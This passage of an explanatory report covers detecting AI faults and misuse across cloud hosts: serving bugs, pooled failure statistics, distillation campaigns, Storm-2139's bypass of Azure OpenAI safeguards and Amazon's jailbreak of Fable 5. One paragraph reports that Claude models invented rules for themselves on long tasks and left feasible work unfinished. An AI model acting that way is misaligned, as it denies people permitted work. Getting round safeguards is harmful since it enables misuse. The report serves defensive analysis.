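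If all three hosts make the error, the weights are the most likely cause, but the hosts may share a bug from running the same version of vLLM. If Moonshot's API gets every date right, its extra software may be correcting a fault in the weights. The best comparison is to run a separate copy of the weights with a checked template and the recommended settings, but this is expensive for a model as large as K3.

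Outside tests can't detect misuse, because the tester writes all the prompts. If a fraud gang used K3 at three hosts to write letters from an invented bank, all three hosts could still pass all of Moonshot's checks, and only they would have a chance of noticing the letters.

Rare failures are difficult to find because a test sends far fewer requests than a busy host handles. If K3 made a dangerous error once in every 100,000 ordinary requests, a host with ten million requests a day would produce about 100 errors daily. A test with 4,000 similar requests would have only a 4% chance of producing one. The tester would need about 69,000 requests for an even chance, and would also have to recognise the error.

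## The 2025 Claude faults and the arithmetic of detecting a shared cause

In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic took a month to fix the earliest one, although most of the problems occurred on its own service. It struggled mainly to recognise bad answers and connect them to a cause. When failures are rarer, each company that serves the model may also see too few of them to tell a fault from chance. If five companies shared weekly counts of failures, without any prompts or outputs, they could usually detect such a fault within a week.

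### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes all three faults. At the time, Anthropic offered Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Claude ran on three types of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs.

The earliest fault was a routing error. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. From 5 August, some ordinary, shorter requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests over its servers, and many more short requests went to the wrong ones.

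The error affected some users much more than others. Once a server had answered a request, follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so one person could get a string of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured the TPU servers behind its API. A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. The answer to an English question could contain a Thai word, and code could have obvious syntax errors. Willison calculated from an early Anthropic notice that Opus 4.1 had given some poor answers for 56.5 hours. The notice almost certainly concerns this fault.

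The third fault was a bug in how Claude selects tokens. On TPUs, part of the calculation of each token's probability ran at 16-bit precision and part at 32-bit, so two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic had noticed one form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), this method returned completely wrong results.

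| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Token-selection bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Start on Anthropic's own service | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) |
| End on Anthropic's own service | Fix from 4 September, complete by 16 September | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
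| Share of requests on Anthropic's own service | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August) | Not published | Not published |
| Amazon Bedrock | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, from 12 August; fix complete by 18 September | None | None |
| Google Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% of requests, 27 August to 16 September | None | None |

Bedrock customers were unlikely to learn about the routing error while it lasted. The notices in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) list only Anthropic's own app, developer console, API and Claude Code as affected. A hospital that used Sonnet 4 on Bedrock and checked that page on 9 September would probably have looked elsewhere for the cause of its bad answers.

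Anthropic does not explain how it obtained the Bedrock figure. Under the rules Amazon described in 2026, Anthropic could not see Bedrock's logs, so Amazon may have supplied the count. Counting misrouted requests requires only metadata (the length of each request and the type of server that answered it), so two companies could work out such a figure together without sharing any prompts.

### Why the diagnosis was slow

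Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent.

The faults also produced a confusing mix of reports. One freight company might find Chinese characters in a customs form, another might get a poor answer from Sonnet 4, and a third, on Vertex AI, would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the server change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change looked routine.

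Running Claude on several types of chip made the search harder. Each type needs its own optimised code, so a change can work on one and fail on another. The token-selection bug appeared on TPUs, but the code that reproduced it there gave correct results on ordinary processors. Even on TPUs, the bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, and a prompt that failed once could work the next time.

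Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If it writes a wrong token in a program, it may then correct the line, so the finished program still passes.

Anthropic's privacy rules then limited how and when engineers could read users' conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback. The engineers knew that people were unhappy, but the rules left them few failed conversations to study. Anthropic's staff could not freely search even the records of its own service, so moving Bedrock's content to Anthropic would not by itself have made the diagnosis quick.

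This is Anthropic's own account, and no outside investigation has confirmed it, but it is detailed and much of it is unflattering to the company. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to build tools for investigating feedback while protecting users' privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters before it releases new serving software.

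### Similar incidents in 2026

The closest incident in 2026 for which Anthropic named the cloud platforms happened on 23 January. When Claude reasons before answering, the reasoning comes with a signature, a code that lets the host check that nobody has altered the reasoning. The customer's software may send both back with its next request. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026), signature errors arose when customers mixed traffic between Bedrock, Vertex AI and Anthropic's API, although each platform worked properly on its own. Anthropic had a fix about two and a half hours after identifying the problem.

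No single company's records would have explained these errors well. A host might log a request with an invalid signature without knowing that the conversation had begun on another platform. The customer's or router's logs would show the switch. A router could even trigger the fault by moving a conversation between hosts without the customer's knowledge.

Outages are much easier to locate. On 30 March, AssemblyAI's *Increase in error rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), a notice to customers of its gateway, which offers models from several companies, attributed Claude errors to a problem at Bedrock. On 2 June, Neural Inverse's *Claude (Anthropic) Outage* (2026) reported that Anthropic's API was down while Bedrock still worked, and the company moved its programming tool's traffic to Bedrock. A failed request returns an error, so a customer with two routes to Claude can find the broken one by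 trying both.

A decline in quality is harder to trace, as Anthropic found in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a month of complaints to three changes Anthropic made to its own products. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered the quality of Claude's programming. Each change reached different users at different times, so together they again looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company took more than a week to find the cause of the forgetting.

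Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected and does not mention the cloud platforms. But customers can also use Claude Code through Bedrock, so some Bedrock customers may have had the same problem while Amazon's service worked normally. Another fault, on 22 and 23 April, lowered the quality of some structured outputs (answers in a fixed format, such as a database record) for almost ten hours. Pingoru (2026), a service that tracks status pages, reproduces the notice, which mentions only Anthropic's API.

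Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, and blamed part of the problem on excessive caution. Anthropic said that during a long task, Claude may invent rules for itself and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. It had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. If the cause is in the models, customers on every cloud should see the same behaviour, though Anthropic named no platforms.

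Anthropic asked users with unfinished tasks to send it their session identifiers, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). Identifiers would probably help less with sessions on Bedrock, because they are most useful to a company that has the session's records. The report also describes hidden restrictions that Anthropic placed on some requests about developing language models when it launched Fable 5 in June. The restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic until Anthropic dropped them on 10 June. While they were in place, a customer who got a worse answer could not have known whether it came from a fault or a deliberate restriction.

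Anthropic can measure common failures like these in its own tests. The same report says that Mythos 5.2 left feasible programming work unfinished in 6–13% of medium- and high-difficulty test sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Such tests usually miss much rarer failures, so the developer has to look for those in ordinary use.

### Five companies and one rare fault

Suppose a model deletes the wrong file in 2 of every million sessions, where a session is one conversation or one task by an AI agent. After an update, the rate rises to 6 per million. Customers run ten million sessions a week through five companies, which handle 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of them.

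Across all five companies, the average number of failures rises from 20 a week to 60. The actual number varies from week to week. If the failures are rare and independent of one another, the Poisson distribution describes this variation. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

To keep false alarms rare, each company sets its alarm at the lowest count that chance alone would reach in fewer than one week in a thousand.

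The smallest company handles 500,000 sessions a week and normally expects one failure. With λ = 1, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures are 0.3679, 0.3679, 0.1839, 0.0613, 0.0153 and 0.0031. They add up to 0.9994, so six or more failures occur by chance in about 0.06% of weeks. The company sets its alarm at six because five or more failures would occur by chance in 0.37% of weeks, which is too often.

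After the update, the company expects three failures a week, triple the earlier rate. With λ = 3, the probabilities of 0 to 5 failures are 0.0498, 0.1494, 0.2240, 0.2240, 0.1680 and 0.1008, which add up to 0.9161. The chance of six or more, enough to set off the company's alarm, is 1 − 0.9161 = 0.0839, or only about 8% in any given week.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Share of sessions | Failures expected normally | Failures expected after the update | Alarm set at | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Chance of an alarm in a week with the fault |
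|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 22 | 0.07% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 12 | 12 | 0.09% | 53.8% |
| 15% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 0.03% | 29.4% |
| 10% | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0.02% | 15.3% |
| 5% | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.06% | 8.4% |
| All five together | 20 | 60 | 36 | 0.08% | 99.97% |

The differences are large because random variation shrinks relative to the expected count as that count grows. The standard deviation of a Poisson count, a measure of its usual spread, is the square root of its expected value. The pooled count has an expected value of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so 60 is almost nine standard deviations above the expected value. The smallest company's count has an expected value and standard deviation of about 1, so 3 is only two standard deviations above.

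A small company can collect more sessions by waiting, but the smallest of the five would need 20 weeks to handle as many as all five together handle in one week. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 only 12 weeks after Fable 5, so many of the company's customers might have moved to another model by the time it had enough evidence.

### Why one alarm is not enough

At least one company will usually notice the fault, even if the companies never talk to each other. The chance that all five miss it in a given week is 0.054 × 0.462 × 0.706 × 0.847 × 0.916, or about 0.014, so at least one alarm goes off in about 99% of weeks with the fault. This is mostly because the largest company rarely misses it.

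So keeping separate records does little to stop the fault from being noticed somewhere. It mainly keeps the companies from learning that they all have the same problem. In about 26% of weeks with the fault, only one company's alarm goes off, and nine times out of ten it is the largest company's. That company would reasonably begin by checking its own recent changes. The company with 15% of the sessions would typically see nine failures instead of three, which is below its alarm level of 11, and might attribute the increase to chance. If the fault is in the model's weights, the largest company could spend weeks looking for it in its serving software.

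It would help a lot if the companies told one another about their alarms. In 72% of weeks with the fault, alarms go off at two or more companies. In normal weeks, two alarms would go off together by chance only about once in 350,000 weeks, so two in the same week would be strong evidence of a shared cause. In the other 28% of weeks with the fault, the companies would need to share the counts that did not set off an alarm.

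### Pooling counts without content

To pool their data, the companies need to share only their weekly counts of failures and sessions for each model version and type of failure. In an average week with the fault, the five companies would report 30, 12, 9, 6 and 3 failures, for a total of 60 in ten million sessions. The sum of independent Poisson counts also follows a Poisson distribution, and its expected value is the sum of theirs. An analyst can therefore compare 60 with the alarm level of 36 as if one company had handled every session. Prompts and outputs would add nothing to this test, though engineers may need a few of them later to find the cause.

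Pooling also reduces false alarms. For a single type of failure, five separate systems would produce a false alarm about every seven years, while the pooled system would produce one about every 24 years. If the companies tracked 200 types, even the pooled system would raise a false alarm about every six weeks, so someone would have to investigate alarms regularly.

The analyst should also look at each company's count separately. Suppose the largest company's alarm goes off. The other four should have about 10 failures between them if the cause is local, and about 30 if it is shared. An analyst who treats 18 or more failures among those four as a sign of a shared cause would recognise 99% of shared faults and mistake 1.4% of local ones for shared.

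All of this depends on the companies counting the same thing. If the largest company started including near misses and its normal count doubled from 10 to 20, the pooled count would average 30 even without a fault. An alarm set at 36 would then go off in about one week in six. The same would happen if traffic grew by half and nobody updated the session totals.

Routers can also cause double counting, because when a customer reaches Bedrock through OpenRouter, both companies may count the same session and the same failure. One solution is for only the host to count sessions, while the router forwards its customers' complaints with request numbers so that the host can spot duplicates. The companies would also have to agree on what a session is, since one agent's task can involve dozens of requests.

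Session totals are commercially sensitive because they show how much each company sells. A neutral body could collect the totals and publish only their sum, but then the companies couldn't compare hosts. It would work better for that body to compare each company's figures itself and tell the companies only whether a rise looked shared or local.

### When counts fail

Counts are of little use if companies do not recognise the failures. If they recognise only one failure in ten, the expected pooled counts fall from 20 and 60 to 2 and 6, the same as in the table for the company with 10% of the sessions. The chance of detecting the fault in a given week then falls from almost 100% to 15%.

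The main obstacle in 2025 was recognizing the faults. The routing error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, or 8,000 per million, which is 4,000 times the normal failure rate in the invented example. Anthropic could count these requests once it knew they had gone to the wrong servers, but it had no reason to before then. On Vertex AI, fewer than 4 requests per million were misrouted, and ordinary complaints would almost certainly never have revealed the error there.

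Some failures are easier to recognise automatically than others. A program can look for Thai characters in an answer to an English question, but the companies would depend on customers' reports to find wrong dates. The pooled figures for wrong dates would therefore measure complaints, which can rise simply because people have read that others are complaining.

Pooling can also hide a fault that affects only one platform. Suppose the failure rate triples only at the company with 20% of the sessions. The pooled failure count rises from 20 to 28 on average, so the pooled alarm has an 8% chance of going off, but the company's own alarm has a 54% chance. Two of the three faults in 2025 occurred only on Anthropic's own service, and independent hosts of open-weight models add local faults. The companies therefore need to keep their own alarms as well as the pooled one.

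Finally, the Poisson calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. In 2025, if a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go to the same server and get more bad answers. If every bad answer counts as a separate failure, a few such users can set off the alarm. Counting each affected user once would reduce this problem. The companies could also set their alarm thresholds using the variation they saw in earlier weeks, which is probably greater than the Poisson formula predicts.

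## Misuse campaigns spread over many accounts and clouds

Pooled counts can reveal a shared fault, but they are much less useful against people who divide their misuse among thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company linked the accounts mainly through its own records. To link accounts at two companies, investigators need a detail that both have recorded, such as a payment card or a network address. Several large developers and cloud companies have agreed to share information about threats, but privacy promises and fear of competition law limit what they exchange.

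### The copying campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three rivals of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

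Anthropic describes proxy networks in general as spreading their traffic across its own API and third-party clouds, but it does not say how many of the 16 million exchanges went through each platform. In February it had no access to content on Bedrock, so its total may come mostly from its own service. If so, the campaigns were larger than the published figures.

Most of the evidence Anthropic lists came from its own records. The accounts it traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic used request metadata to identify individual researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff there. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's public product plans.

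Other companies helped "in some cases", when they had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic does not name these partners or link them to a particular campaign. It describes their evidence as corroboration, which suggests the partners confirmed suspicions Anthropic already had. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot easily check its attributions because it published its conclusions without the underlying logs.

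The campaigns grew after February. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes further copying by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Such totals depend heavily on which accounts analysts attribute to an actor. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract 28 million responses between 22 April and 5 June. The September total is more than five times as large, but it covers a longer, partly overlapping period. Traffic may have risen over the summer, or Anthropic may have since connected more accounts to Alibaba.

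Some of this copying sent records where customers would not expect. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot had presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude. Many of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data, and came from people who had reached the Chinese models through routing services. A freight company that chose Kimi through a router could therefore have had its customs forms sent to Anthropic.

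SenseTime, another of the seven, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. Applications and routing services had logged their users' exchanges and sold them. The original requests came from genuine users, so a host examining them would have found no trace of SenseTime. Anthropic may have discovered the purchase only because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software.

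### Why counts miss one actor with many accounts

Anthropic's September figures give a rough average of the traffic per account in four of the campaigns. These averages don't capture differences between accounts, but they show how little traffic each one may need to carry.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
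| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

An office worker could easily send six requests a day, and a software company that uses Claude for programming could send 280. The overall total would not help much with detection either. If all the companies that sell Claude together handled 100 million requests a day, Moonshot's forwarding would have added about 30,000, or 0.03%, which is too small to distinguish from normal day-to-day variation.

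The requests can look just as ordinary. In one example from Anthropic, a prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looked suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. *Adversarial Distillation*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that each of the common methods of copying a model also has harmless uses. A company that counted data-analysis prompts would therefore learn very little until it knew that a few people were behind thousands of them.

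### Recognising the same actor at two companies

A shared payment card is useful evidence that accounts at Anthropic and Amazon are linked, but only Amazon has the card details for a Bedrock account. Each host can record the network address a request comes from, but if the request came through a router, that address is normally the router's. A behavioural fingerprint describes how an account acts, for example when it sends requests, which tasks it repeats and what wording its prompts share. Comparing wording requires stored content, so it does not work under zero data retention (ZDR).

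Any of these signals can also match by coincidence. Suppose Anthropic and Amazon each have a million accounts, and 1,000 actors have one account at each company. There are 10¹² possible pairs of accounts across the two companies. If a fingerprint matches in one of every million pairs of unrelated accounts, comparing all the pairs would produce about a million false matches and at most 1,000 real ones. If the companies also required a matching network address, and one in 100,000 of the falsely matched pairs shared an address, only about ten false matches would remain.

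That calculation assumes the two details are independent, which they often aren't. Two programmers in the same office may share both an address and a way of writing prompts, so the real number of false matches would be higher.

Starting from a known suspect is much easier than comparing everyone, and it exposes far fewer innocent customers. If Anthropic has caught one account and gives Amazon its fingerprint, Amazon makes a million comparisons and should expect about one false match. But this approach would not find a fraud gang that neither company already suspected.

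Even a correct match may point to the wrong people. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for virus research and found that it was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem because the payment card belongs to the victim. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, an attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

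According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, several recent Claude models can read the encrypted reasoning that customers send back with a request only if the request comes from the account that produced the reasoning or a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts within one AWS organisation, one Google Cloud organisation or one organisation on its own platform. The document does not mention links between platforms, so a company's Amazon and Google accounts may count as unrelated.

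A related check, which covers Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, makes it harder for users to extract the reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation. These checks can obstruct copying on each cloud without anyone pooling customer records, but they do not identify the person behind the accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates that new methods cut the data harvested by 90–99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted, and adds that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The estimate can cover only the copying that Anthropic recognises, but a fall of that size suggests that blocking the valuable output can work better than chasing each new account.

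### Storm-2139 and the host's view

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that sold access to other people's accounts on AI services, including Azure OpenAI. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how members broke into the accounts using customer credentials exposed on public sites, then altered the services to get around the safeguards. Buyers also received instructions, and they used the access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

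In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court let it seize a website the group depended on. After the court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated about each other's identities in online channels that Microsoft was watching. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Microsoft then named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it had identified two more people in the United States.

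Microsoft does not explain how it first noticed the misuse. Its abuse checks on Azure may have flagged the traffic, or customers may have noticed unexpected charges. Records of a stolen account identify its owner rather than the people misusing it, so Microsoft drew on the website, the online chatter and the tips to find those who had used the credentials. It obtained much of this evidence only because it had gone to court.

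Microsoft does not say in its account what it told OpenAI, or when. Before the case became public, OpenAI probably depended on Microsoft for any details. The group had also abused other AI services, whose operators may have held further evidence.

Anthropic could investigate the copying campaigns from its own API records, but OpenAI had no comparable records of Storm-2139's use of Azure. A developer would have needed names, addresses or fingerprints from Microsoft to find out whether the group also had accounts on the developer's own service.

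### What developers say they cannot see

Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable examples, not typical misuse. They cover only operations it found and stopped, so they cannot show how many it missed. Its figures for the copying campaigns count "observed" exchanges, again without a breakdown by platform.

In one case, a Chinese app studio built a network of more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. Other companies' models suggested replies for paid human workers and handled images. Anthropic saw about 2.36 million messages, but concluded that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. It shared details with the other AI providers and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided detection in their stores.

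Zhipu split its work between models from two American developers. It had one company's model solve hacking challenges and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Each company could see its own part of the exercise but might not have recognised the whole from it.

Anthropic said in February that no company could deal with distillation alone, and that sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities gave a fuller picture. In October it again called for model developers and the cloud platforms that run their models to cooperate, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

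Studies of ordinary use have similar gaps. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the tasks people give Claude. The September 2025 edition drew on conversations in Anthropic's own apps and traffic on its own API, so it left out any bank that used Claude only through Bedrock. If many banks moved from Anthropic's API to Bedrock, financial work would appear to decline in the Index even if those banks used Claude more. The Index is meant for studying the economy and does not cover all Claude use, let alone all misuse.

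### Objections to sharing identifiers

Details that could expose a fraud gang could also identify a journalist or a dissident. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of 'fraudulent accounts'* relays a complaint from a user of the social network X, who took the February announcement to mean that Anthropic could easily identify supposedly anonymous users. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic did trace requests to particular researchers. If companies shared such findings, firms a customer had never dealt with could learn who the customer was, and one mistaken match could lock someone out of several services at once.

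Companies could exchange hashes instead of names and card numbers, but anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one in the same way and look for matches. A secret key makes this harder for outsiders, but not for a company that holds the key. Ordinary hashes also work poorly for comparing prompts, because changing a single letter produces a different hash. If an attacker sent hundreds of variations of a prompt, their hashes would appear unrelated.

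Competition law is another obstacle. Competitors could use a shared list to divide the market or agree on whom to exclude. In the copying cases, the suspects are also competitors. The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, which left company lawyers with less guidance, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The article cites a think tank's list of details worth sharing to counter distillation: account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts.

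In July 2026, members of both US parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill to protect companies that share information in good faith about certain AI security risks. The bill covers distillation if China, Russia, North Korea or Iran is behind it and it poses a significant threat to national security. It would probably not cover letters from an invented bank or wrong dates on customs forms. The Just Security article supporting the bill was written by people who developed an earlier proposal on the subject, so they are not neutral about the need for it. Companies that have commercial reasons to keep their records to themselves may also use competition law as an excuse.

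### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, runs the main published arrangement for sharing such information between these companies. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its members were those four companies, Amazon and Meta. The Forum therefore includes Anthropic, OpenAI and the three large cloud companies that sell their models.

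All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its *Progress Update* gives examples of threat information, including potential attackers, their methods and technical indicators of an attack. Members had by then shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols.

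Model copying seems to fit the agreement better than ordinary fraud does. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts. But Meserole said in testimony quoted by Just Security that competition law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

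The agreement covers risks unique to frontier AI, the most capable models, so it might not apply to a gang that used Claude to write fraudulent letters. Its definition of vulnerabilities includes flaws that compromise a model's intended functionality. Read broadly, this definition could include a model that swaps days and months in dates, although the Forum's examples all involve attackers.

Most routers and independent hosts are small companies, which are outside the Forum. If the gang sent part of its work through OpenRouter, OpenRouter would be the company best able to connect the gang's requests to different models, but it would not be a party to the agreement. Frontier Model Forum (2026), a brief from May, called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share information. Participation is voluntary even for members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind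 Information-Sharing Agreement*. If Amazon found the gang's Bedrock account, it could join the Forum's discussions without telling Anthropic about the account.

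## Amazon's June 2026 safeguard report and what resellers owe developers

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and Amazon's chief executive told US officials about it on 11 June. The government restricted the model the next day, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone until 1 July. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic as well, but exactly when is unclear. The published terms for Claude and GPT models do not appear to require any reseller to tell the developer about a safety problem. Private contracts between the companies might, but their terms are unknown.

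### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use such models to find and repair software weaknesses. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, a reseller of Claude and an investor in Anthropic. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected.

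Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, while stress-testing the new model. The researchers concluded that it gave access to information that could help in a cyberattack. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled for another reason. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models.

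Accounts differ on how far Amazon volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe the disclosure as almost accidental. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. If officials did ask, Amazon had less freedom to wait for Anthropic's response before answering. Axios counted at least five other companies that called senior officials with concerns on Thursday evening or Friday morning.

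Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred foreign nationals from using either version, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both versions for everyone.

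The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

### When Anthropic learned of the finding

The best evidence that Amazon told Anthropic first is a single sentence by Herrera and Nolan, who write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". They place this before Jassy's call but give no date or source for it. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had written in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

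Anthropic's statements do not settle the order of events, but they indicate that by the evening of 12 June the company had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the government's order. The wording suggests that the government had not confirmed which report it was relying on. Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence, but it did not say who had given it the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. That criticism makes sense only if Anthropic knew about the finding before the order.

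Amazon therefore probably told Anthropic before the order, and perhaps before Jassy's call. Even so, Anthropic can't have had much warning. If Amazon began testing after the release, at most two days passed before the White House heard about the finding. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to block the technique, finishing during the two and a half weeks the model was offline. Two days would probably not have been enough for that, although Anthropic could have suspended the model within hours, as it did on 12 June.

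In software security, the person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker and allows time to fix it. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, made this point about the Fable case to Roytburg (2026), arguing that jailbreaks are a permanent problem and that the normal response is to let the company patch them, without export controls.

### A finding from tests, not from customers

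Amazon's researchers found the weakness with prompts they wrote themselves, not by watching how customers used Claude, so they had a full record of the prompts and the model's answers. They could give Anthropic all of it without revealing anything about a customer or breaking Amazon's promises about customer content on Bedrock.

This makes the case about as easy for a reseller to report as any safety case could be. Amazon would find it harder to report a pattern in customers' requests, because it would have to work out what it could disclose and might have only some of the evidence.

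Customer records could still have helped after the discovery, because a developer that knows how a jailbreak works can search stored prompts for other people who have used it. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, though Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. The companies that held Fable prompts from 9 to 12 June could have looked for signs of such use. On the day of the order, Anthropic defended its 30-day retention rule by saying that stored data helps it research jailbreaks, but neither that statement nor its later account mentions a search.

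This kind of search depends on whoever finds the technique sharing it. If Amazon had told only the government, neither Anthropic nor Google would have known what to look for in its own records.

### The dispute over severity

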